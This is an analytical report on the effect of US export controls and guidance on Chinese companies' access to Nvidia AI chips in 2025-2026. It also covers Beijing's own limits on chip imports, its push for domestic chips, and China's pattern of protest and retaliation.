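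Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese customs data in SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). That was more than in all of 2024, so Malaysia's boom was well under way before any gap in enforcement opened. FDD cites a surge in orders to Southeast Asia over the following year, but some of those chips were for American companies. The largest US cloud providers were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan.

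Nvidia's own accounts suggest that it sold few chips directly to Chinese subsidiaries, at least at first. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of its revenue. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia said that 99% of the revenue from controlled data centre chips billed there came from customers based in the United States. All other customers billed in Singapore therefore bought at most about $100 million of these chips. These figures don't show who ended up with the chips, since an American customer can be a server maker that resells them. They also cover only about the first eleven weeks of the gap.

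Chinese companies could at least afford the estimated hundreds of thousands of chips. At the price of ByteDance's Malaysian project, about $70,000 per chip including the rest of the system, 200,000 chips would cost about $14 billion. ByteDance alone reportedly planned to spend about that much on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy them for use in China, according to TechRepublic.

Sales of 200,000 B200s would also probably have left more evidence than one anonymous estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts a B200 as roughly two and a half H100s, so that many would equal about half of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The Next Web said only that Alibaba could have bought Blackwell servers through a subsidiary, and the best-documented Blackwell projects of Chinese companies abroad are all rentals. Chinese subsidiaries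 may well have bought a significant number of chips, but the public evidence is too limited to show whether they bought ten thousand or several hundred thousand.

### Rented and smuggled chips

The evidence on renting is better, because reporters have described individual deals. Besides ByteDance's plan for 36,000 chips, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Tan, who recounts both cases, notes that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. Reporters have not given the number of chips Alibaba rented in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot, the Financial Times' sources said that Chinese companies had been moving training abroad since Washington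 restricted the H20 in April 2025.

King puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of any mix of chips as a number of H100s. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't run clouds and chips set aside for American AI labs. This left about 9 million that customers could rent, and Chinese companies cannot have rented them all. The lower figure is based on deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it.

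Two other estimates support a figure near the bottom of that range. King reports that analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million H100-equivalents. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, by the economist Garcia Herrero (2026), cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Taking 23% of that total gives about 640,000, close to King's lower figure. The ranges are wide, so the match may be partly luck, but renting was clearly a major source of computing power for Chinese companies, and the guidance did not restrict it.

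Smuggling was also a major source of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates. One started from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, and assumed that most cases go undetected. The other multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell. The result excludes chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad, so it doesn't measure how many their subsidiaries bought and kept there.

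Smuggling and purchases by subsidiaries can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, writes that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The headquarters rule applies to the chips still in Megaspeed's data centres only if its ultimate parent is Chinese, in which case they are an example of what BIS wanted to stop.

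### What Chinese companies lost

He Yongqian was right that American controls have seriously harmed Chinese companies, if harm means having far fewer good chips than they want. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Renting and smuggling make up only part of the difference. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to leading Chinese AI firms, reported in May 2026 that shortages of computing power were holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI had about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

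Washington would not dispute most of this, since the controls are meant to limit China's computing power. It could fairly reply that Beijing causes part of the shortage by discouraging its companies from buying the chips that Washington does allow. American AI labs are short of chips too, but they can buy the best ones, and Chinese labs would surely have bought many more Blackwells if Washington had let them.

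Harm from the guidance itself is much harder to find. The shortage that Understanding AI described existed before BIS published the guidance. Liu reported on 6 June that lawyers and industry insiders expected far more limited effects than the political reaction suggested. No Chinese company appears to have announced a cancelled order, a lost data centre or a financial loss because of the guidance.

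Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, came close to its server limit later that summer and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. The article attributes this to good models attracting more users and does not mention the guidance as a cause. Moonshot's trouble shows how tight its computing supply was, which supports the ministry's complaint about the controls in general but not a claim that the guidance itself did harm.

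The guidance probably harmed some companies. A Chinese group that had planned to buy servers for its own data centre in Johor now had to rent them or find a partner to buy them. It would have to pay the owner a profit, and it could lose access when the contract ended. It also could not count on finding enough chips to rent quickly, because every cloud that Nvidia supplied was running its chips at full capacity by August, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Small Chinese firms may have suffered more than ByteDance or Tencent, which can promise a data centre operator years of business. Even so, the harm was much smaller than losing access to Blackwell chips would have been.

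### Nvidia's and AMD's sales

The ministry's second claim was about the chip industry, which export controls could hurt by reducing chipmakers' sales, delaying the data centres that use their chips, or disrupting chip production. Only disrupted production is clearly damage to a supply chain, though any of the three could matter to the companies involved.

Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, and its later results are consistent with that. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, eight weeks after the guidance. Revenue was up 18% from the previous quarter and more than double the figure for a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from the data centre business. Nvidia could still have lost some Chinese customers while growing this fast, so the growth alone doesn't prove that the guidance had no effect on it.

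Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the following fiscal year, but that Nvidia expected to grow only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. While supply is short, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia goes to another buyer, so the US guidance changes who gets the chips much more than how many Nvidia sells.

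The wider controls have cost Nvidia far more, and its sales to China had barely recovered by the summer of 2026. It shipped H200 chips to customers in China that quarter under US licences, but they made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue, or under $890 million. The company still assumed no such sales in its forecast.

The effect on AMD is less clear. AMD did not immediately respond to Reuters on 31 May, and unlike Nvidia, it had not said publicly that it already needed licences. If it had been selling MI350x chips to Chinese subsidiaries, it could have lost those customers. But demand for AI chips was high enough that AMD could probably have found other buyers.

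### Data centres in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies are important customers for data centres in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand, it is above 45%.

These figures do not measure how much capacity the guidance affected. Most data centres in the region are colocation centres, where the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The guidance affected only Chinese tenants that buy their own AI servers, but Garcia Herrero's estimate also includes those that rent servers from a local cloud company. A Chinese-linked data centre may also hold servers that are not used for AI.

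The guidance does not seem to have delayed any named project in June. Events in November show what a serious shock to these data centres looks like. Within about two weeks of the new rule on remote access:

- Nvidia told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).
- Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell, and data centres in Asia looked for American customers, as Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*.
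- Lenders delayed or reviewed four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal, according to Bloomberg's reporting as recounted by Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*.

The November rule was much broader, so the guidance should not be expected to have had effects as large. But the comparison shows that suppliers, renters and banks react quickly and visibly when American rules threaten the region's data centres. If the guidance had seriously disrupted those data centres, at least some similar signs should have appeared in the summer.

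### Chip production

BIS's guidance did not regulate chip manufacturing, and chip production kept rising afterwards. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the total computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

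The industry had a serious shortage of memory chips in 2026, and prices were rising faster than Nvidia had expected. Kress told investors that the AI boom was largely responsible. The guidance did not cause the shortage. If fewer Chinese companies had been able to buy AI chips, the shortage would have eased slightly, though other customers were waiting to buy them.

He Yongqian has a somewhat better case if she meant the controls as a whole. Washington's repeated changes to its limits have made planning difficult for chipmakers, and Nvidia's write-off of H20 stock is an example of the disruption. The controls can also provoke retaliation that spreads to other industries. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 were partly a response to the affiliates rule, though Tan notes that American tariffs also contributed. But Beijing chose to impose the rare-earth controls, so it shares responsibility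 for the damage.

China also has more reason than the United States to worry about supply chains. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. This exposure makes the ministry's concern about stability more credible, but it doesn't show that a shock has happened. Years of controls have made the chip trade less predictable and shut Chinese buyers out of much of it, while global production of AI chips has grown very quickly. It is an exaggeration to say that the policy as a whole is "seriously shaking" the industry's supply chains, and there is almost no evidence that the guidance of 31 May did so.

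## China's own limits on American chips and its push for domestic ones

Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases of American chips for almost a year when He Yongqian protested on 4 June 2026 about American limits on chip sales. The US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but almost none of the chips had reached them, mainly because the Chinese government was holding up the orders to protect Chinese chipmakers.

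Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia chips weaken the ministry's broader complaint about harm to Chinese companies, because they were causing some of the same harm. They don't contradict the protest, since they applied on the Chinese mainland, while the US guidance of 31 May was about what Chinese companies could buy abroad.

### What Beijing restricted

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. State media warned that foreign chips could allow outsiders to spy on Chinese systems or shut them down, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. The regulator does not appear to have published evidence of a backdoor. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it had found a real risk or wanted a reason to discourage sales, which is the same doubt Beijing raises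 about Washington's security arguments.

In August 2025 regulators asked Chinese companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*. By November they had reportedly barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company.

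In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had also restricted new data centres with any state funding to Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Most data centres in China have had some state funding, so the rule could affect many private companies. One private company had already suspended a project in the north-west that was going to use Nvidia chips.

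Chinese customs then blocked Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, and about two weeks later Beijing conditionally approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The three companies could import more than 400,000 chips in total. But a source told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not turning the approvals into orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. Officials had also discussed requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips in return for permission to import foreign ones, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*.

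Every H200 purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In May the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Beijing had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in its own industry. Later reports support his account, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Beijing. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

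Beijing then relented slightly in July, when officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong.

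The industry ministry was more willing to allow purchases of the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. In September it told some companies that the government intended to approve their purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

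| Limit | June 2026 | Latest position, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions about the H20 | no published finding; Nvidia had recently shipped no Hopper chips to China | no published finding |
| Requests not to order Nvidia chips | no sign of a general withdrawal | exceptions for some H200s and, it seems, the RTX Pro 5500 |
| Chinese chips only in state-funded data centres | no sign of withdrawal | no sign of withdrawal |
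| Case-by-case approval of H200 imports | almost no deliveries | small deliveries; no approval for large volumes |

The limits on the H200 made the chip more expensive for Chinese buyers. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, compared with about $70,000 for each of the newer Blackwell chips in ByteDance's Malaysian project. US controls explain part of the difference, but with 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing's import policy must explain a good deal of it too.

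### Whether the limits reached data centres abroad

None of the reported limits stopped Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips abroad. The planning agency controlled imports into the mainland, and the rule on state-funded data centres seems to have covered only projects in China. Reuters' sources did not know whether that rule applied in every province.

To support domestic chipmakers, Beijing required companies to use most of their H200 chips outside the mainland, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*. Regulators let companies send them to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, and engineers on the mainland can use chips there over a network. But Hong Kong has too few AI data centres to run that many H200s, so this permission was of limited use. Sending chips there also doesn't avoid the US headquarters rule.

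Chinese companies' spending also suggests that they felt free to use Nvidia chips abroad. Tencent signed its deal for Blackwell capacity in Japan four months after regulators asked companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips. A year later, Alibaba still planned overseas spending on Nvidia hardware that exceeded Tencent's, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Any limits that officials may have set privately still allowed very large deals.

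The May guidance therefore hardly overlapped with Beijing's limits. Washington was restricting Blackwell purchases by Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia, where Beijing had no known objection to the chips.

### Self-reliance as a policy

Self-reliance in chips means that China could keep building and running AI systems even if every foreign supplier stopped selling to it. China would have to make enough chips of adequate quality, though they would not have to be the best in the world.

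Developers are used to CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, and moving their work to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes time and money. While developers stay with Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers have less revenue to invest and fewer users to find faults in their products, making it harder to improve them enough to win developers over. Beijing gives these companies customers before they can compete on quality by reserving state-funded data centres for Chinese chips.

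Opponents of buying the H200 also point to the H20, which Chinese companies had built systems around before Washington cut off sales in April 2025. According to Wang and Delach, the state newspaper Economic Daily argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not repair the damage to trust. The cutoff is a good reason not to depend on Nvidia, but a weaker reason to refuse its chips altogether. Chips already in Chinese data centres keep working after Washington bans further sales, although their owners can't count on buying more.

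Some people in China's chip industry have argued for imports. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* by MERICS, a German research institute on China. MERICS thinks Beijing is trying to pursue both self-reliance and AI growth by letting a few leading AI companies buy the H200 while steering smaller ones towards Chinese chips.

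On 9 June, five days after the ministry's protest, Bloomberg reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years (*China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, The Edge Singapore). Chinese companies would supply at least 80% of the core technologies, including chips, according to Fortune (2026).

The plan probably wasn't a response to Washington, despite its timing. Officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025, according to *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) by the consultancy Trivium China. Trivium also considers the sum small. Spread evenly, it comes to about $59 billion a year for the whole country. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than half that annual amount in RTX Pro 5500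 cards alone.

### Whether US controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Chinese state media often argue that American controls backfire by helping Chinese chipmakers, as Global Times did on 1 June. Some Western writers agree. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, for example, argues that US policy spurred Chinese investment instead of constraining China.

There is good evidence that the controls bring Chinese chipmakers more customers, but so far little evidence that they leave China with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

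Nvidia says its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero. In June 2026 Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon looked set to dominate the country's AI server market (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). By August analysts expected Chinese chips to supply 90% of domestic demand, according to a Tom's Hardware headline (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

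Market share is a poor measure of Chinese chipmakers' progress. If Nvidia sells nothing in China, they have nearly the whole market however few chips they make. US restrictions are also not the only reason for their gains. Nvidia had US licences to sell H200s in China in 2026, but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access is a clearer case of American controls pushing customers towards Chinese chips. In response, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Huawei was already Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier, and ByteDance planned to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon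 while spending more on its own chips.

The same companies were struggling to find enough of them. Reuters' sources said that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding because the United States also restricts the equipment it needs. The November rule made it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad. TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and generally steered the designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip. A worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory was another obstacle.

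American controls on finished chips send customers to Chinese chipmakers, but controls on equipment and foreign factories prevent those chipmakers from serving all of them. State media emphasise the new customers and say much less about the limits on production.

In September, Huawei said it would release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, three quarters earlier than planned, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Ascend 960 goes on sale in 2027, but the earlier release will not help much if Chinese factories can't produce the chip in large numbers. Huawei was narrowing the gap with Nvidia's top chips but still trailed them (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

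In July, Beijing proposed using Chinese chips for inference but allowing H200s for training, so officials probably thought that Huawei and its rivals could handle everyday use but could not yet replace Nvidia in building the best models.

For now, the controls are slowing Chinese AI. Chinese companies already owned much less computing power than their American rivals, and the November rule threatened the rented capacity that partly filled the gap. The start-up Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. On 19 November Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." These companies would all prefer easier access to Nvidia's chips, which gives them some reason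 to stress the damage, but they also have reason to play it down because their shareholders dislike bad news.

State media could still prove right in the long run. Building chip factories and persuading developers to change software take years, and guaranteed demand will help with both. If Chinese factories catch up by the early 2030s, it may be fair to say the controls sped that up. The evidence from late 2026 can't settle this, but it shows that the harm came before any benefit. The guidance of 31 May probably had little effect either way, because Chinese companies could keep renting Blackwell chips for another five months.

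### Whether Beijing's two positions conflict

A government can object to an embargo without wanting unlimited imports, so Beijing is not necessarily being hypocritical when it condemns Washington for denying chips to Chinese companies while denying them chips itself. China, for example, puts an extra tariff on Australian beef above a quota, but it would still have a reason to complain if Australia refused to sell it any. Beijing can open or close its own market as Chinese factories improve, but it has no such control over a US licence requirement.

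On this more charitable reading, Beijing wants to decide for itself how quickly China stops relying on Nvidia. Chinese companies train models on foreign chips, preferably abroad, while domestic chipmakers get the customers at home. That would explain why officials allowed some H200s for training but kept most of them off the mainland. It would also explain why the ministry objected to a rule about Chinese subsidiaries abroad, since they could use Nvidia's chips without taking sales from Huawei on the mainland.

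On the charitable reading, China's position is not contradictory, but some of the criticism still holds. He Yongqian said that American controls seriously harm Chinese companies. By leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing harms some of the same companies in much the same way. She also demanded an end to discriminatory measures while Chinese officials were telling data centres to remove chips because they were foreign. China had complained to the WTO about unpublished American licence requirements, but Beijing has been at least as opaque, since companies and reporters learned of most of its limits through private instructions and anonymous sources.

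Beijing may also have no single plan, with each agency doing its own job. The internet regulator questioned Nvidia's security, customs blocked a chip that other officials approved two weeks later, and the industry ministry prepared to let companies buy millions of graphics cards. Most reports about the import limits do not mention the Commerce Ministry, which made the protest.

Beijing's treatment of chips abroad is the best available evidence for the charitable reading. If Beijing had wanted Chinese companies to give up Nvidia everywhere, it could have discouraged Tencent and ByteDance from renting Nvidia chips abroad, and there is no sign that it did. If Chinese negotiators asked for access to Blackwell chips abroad and offered something in return, that would be stronger evidence. Neither government's published account of the May summit mentions AI chips, which suggests that access to them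 was not among Beijing's main demands, though the two sides could have discussed it privately.

Beijing's handling of the H200s in Hong Kong is another test of its motives. Chinese AI companies stand to lose much of their rented capacity under the November rule, and Chinese factories can't fill the gap. If Beijing is managing a gradual switch to Chinese chips, it now has a strong reason to let more H200s into the mainland. Keeping them out while Chinese AI companies fall behind would show that it cares more about protecting domestic chipmakers than about supplying the companies whose "legitimate rights and interests" the ministry defended in June. Nobody had reported a large release of the chips by early December.

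## When China protests and when it retaliates

On 22 June 2026, less than three weeks after He Yongqian's reply on chips, the Chinese government announced penalties against 56 American companies. It was retaliating for a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies", which named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent but did not stop them from buying chips. The guidance of 31 May did limit what Chinese companies could buy, but the ministry only criticised it.

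### The steps of an official response

Chinese ministries use a small stock of phrases when they object to a foreign measure. The Ministry of Commerce does not publish a scale for them, but its statements suggest one with five steps:

1. Taking note: the ministry says it has "noted the situation" and commits itself to nothing.
2. Stating opposition: China "opposes" or "firmly opposes" the measure.
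3. "Strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" (强烈不满，坚决反对): the ministry adds displeasure at this particular act.
4. A conditional threat: China will retaliate if Washington does not change course.
5. A countermeasure: China imposes a penalty or restriction.

On 4 June He Yongqian went no further than the second step, and her statement was fairly weak. By saying that China had "always opposed" such controls, she treated the guidance as a continuation of earlier ones.

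A promise to take "necessary measures" is harder to place. It sounds like a threat, but China could fulfil it with another protest or a lawsuit, so it belongs somewhere between the third and fourth steps.

The steps rank responses by strength and need not occur in order. In a single short statement on 13 June, MOFCOM took note of the Pentagon's list, expressed strong dissatisfaction and threatened countermeasures. A threat doesn't always lead to a penalty.

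### China's legal tools

China built most of its legal tools for retaliation after 2020. The closest to the American Entity List is the export control list, which the ministry calls the "Export Restricted Namelist" in its English texts. It is based on China's Export Control Law and its regulations on dual-use items. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, exporters may not send dual-use goods to a listed company and must stop any shipments under way. They can apply to the ministry for an exception.

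The ban also applies to people outside China, a practice Beijing calls "long-arm jurisdiction" when the United States does it. For example, a trader in Malaysia who resells Chinese drone parts to a listed American company would break Chinese law.

China can use its unreliable entity list to bar a foreign company from trading with China or making new investments there. In April 2025 the government added 11 American entities to the list, citing the list's provisions and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Xinhua. Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with a listed entity.

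The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in 2021, targets people and organisations that help make or carry out foreign sanctions against China. The government can refuse them visas, freeze their assets in China and forbid anyone there to do business with them. China could therefore penalise a company for obeying an American sanction.

Beijing can also retaliate with ordinary administrative powers. It can tell government agencies not to buy a company's products, start a security review of an import or slow export licences. These measures are easy to adjust or withdraw.

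### The June reply beside five others

| US measure | Key words in the Chinese reply | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, 13 May 2025 | "unilateral bullying"; "resolute actions" if the US persists | no known countermeasure | protest after 6 days |
| Affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | firm opposition; "necessary measures" | rare-earth controls, later suspended | action after 10 days |
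| Guidance on the headquarters rule, 31 May 2026 | "always opposed"; no threat | none | protest after 4 days |
| Pentagon list, 8 June 2026 | "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition"; "resolute and effective countermeasures" otherwise | penalties on 56 US entities | protest after 5 days, action after 14 |
| Telecommunications and other curbs since late 2025 | "necessary response"; more to come if the US adds restrictions | several countermeasures on 5 August 2026 | up to about nine months |
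| Remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | strong dissatisfaction, firm opposition; countermeasures if the US persists | none known by early December | protest after 1 day |

Of the six replies, only the June one contains neither a threat nor a promise of measures. But the six disputes are among the best known of the period, and a sample that also included minor American measures would probably contain more replies like June's.

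### Huawei's chips and the affiliates rule

The May 2025 guidance on Huawei most closely resembles the June case, because BIS was again interpreting existing rules. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" might violate American export controls, then softened its announcement to a warning about risk. On 19 May the ministry replied that the change of wording had not removed the discrimination, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*.

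The ministry had already complained privately through the channel for trade talks. In public it accused Washington of trying to control how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China, and of violating the consensus that the two governments had just reached in Geneva. "Tripping others up won't make you run faster," it said. It ended with a threat, but China does not seem to have taken any countermeasure aimed at the guidance.

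That guidance threatened China's plan for self-reliance, which Beijing cares about more than access to Nvidia chips abroad. The plan depends on Huawei's customers at home, and Huawei would have lost customers there if companies had stopped using its Ascend chips for fear of American penalties. The headquarters rule doesn't pose that danger and may even help Huawei a little.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 led to the most forceful response. The rule extended restrictions to many Chinese companies that had previously faced none. The ministry condemned it and promised to take necessary measures. Ten days later, the ministry announced its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need.

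The link to the affiliates rule is partly an inference, since American tariffs also contributed. But the two governments suspended these measures together in the truce that followed, which supports the link. From Beijing's point of view, the escalation had worked because it had pressured Washington into shelving the rule.

### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon's list bars the US military from contracting directly with the companies on it and, from 30 June 2027, from buying goods or services they produce, according to Arnold & Porter. The list does not ban trade, but it can lead to other restrictions, particularly for biotechnology companies, and it damages a company's reputation. Alibaba and the pharmaceutical services company WuXi AppTec both sued to get off it.

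The ministry's statement of 13 June was much harsher than its reply on chips nine days earlier. It said that Washington had disregarded the consensus from the leaders' meeting in Beijing, and demanded that Washington revoke the designations "without delay" or bear all the consequences. Bloomberg Law's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026) translated the threatened countermeasures as "resolute and forceful".

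Nine days later, the Commerce Ministry put ten American companies on its export control list. They included Red Cat Holdings and Teal Drones, which make drones, and USA Rare Earth. The Ministry of Finance told government buyers not to purchase products made by 46 others, among them Lockheed Martin and the defence technology company Shield AI. It exempted American-funded businesses in China.

The penalties were narrower than the threat had suggested. The Pentagon had listed consumer technology and biotechnology companies, but Beijing did not penalise their American counterparts. It mostly chose defence companies, which sold little to China anyway, and some of them were already on the unreliable entity list. Arnold & Porter suggests that Beijing wanted to avoid a serious escalation. The penalties on USA Rare Earth may matter more in practice, because American rare-earth producers are trying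 to build supply chains that do not depend on China.

At MOFCOM's regular press conference on 25 June, a reporter asked whether the Pentagon's list would affect the results of the May summit. The spokesperson explained the penalties and urged Washington to help develop a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", without saying that the list would affect the results. Beijing had retaliated but still treated the summit's results as worth keeping.

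### The August package and the October protest

On 5 August China responded to a series of American restrictions at once. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), the ministry complained that the US Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly restricted Chinese companies since the two countries' leaders met in Busan. Those restrictions affected telecommunications operators, testing laboratories, drones, consumer routers and submarine cables. The ministry also objected to recent American limits on imports of advanced robotics equipment and power inverters.

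China took four main steps:

- It began reviewing each export of drones, key drone components and related technology to the United States separately, and withdrew the simpler licensing procedures.
- It banned people and organisations in China from dealing with six American entities, which it said had helped Washington impose sanctions over Xinjiang.
- It opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers.
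- It stopped American certification agencies from carrying out follow-up factory inspections for the bodies that run China's compulsory product certification.

Parts of the package mirror the American measures. China restricted drone exports after Washington restricted Chinese drones, and limited the work of American inspectors after Washington acted against Chinese laboratories. The six entities do not fit this pattern, because their alleged offence had nothing to do with telecommunications. Beijing evidently also used the occasion to respond to an older grievance.

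The ministry called its measures "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations, but it threatened more if Washington kept adding restrictions. It did not mention chips among the American curbs it named, although the guidance was then only nine weeks old. If Beijing had been holding back a response to the headquarters rule, August would have been a convenient time to deliver it.

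In October the ministry went back to protesting without announcing a countermeasure. After Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, the ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The same statement condemned American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, but also asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. The American order was new and aimed directly at Chinese AI companies, so even that combination does not guarantee that China will retaliate.

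### What the November rule restricts

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on renting advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security), so Beijing could hardly dismiss it as the work of one agency.

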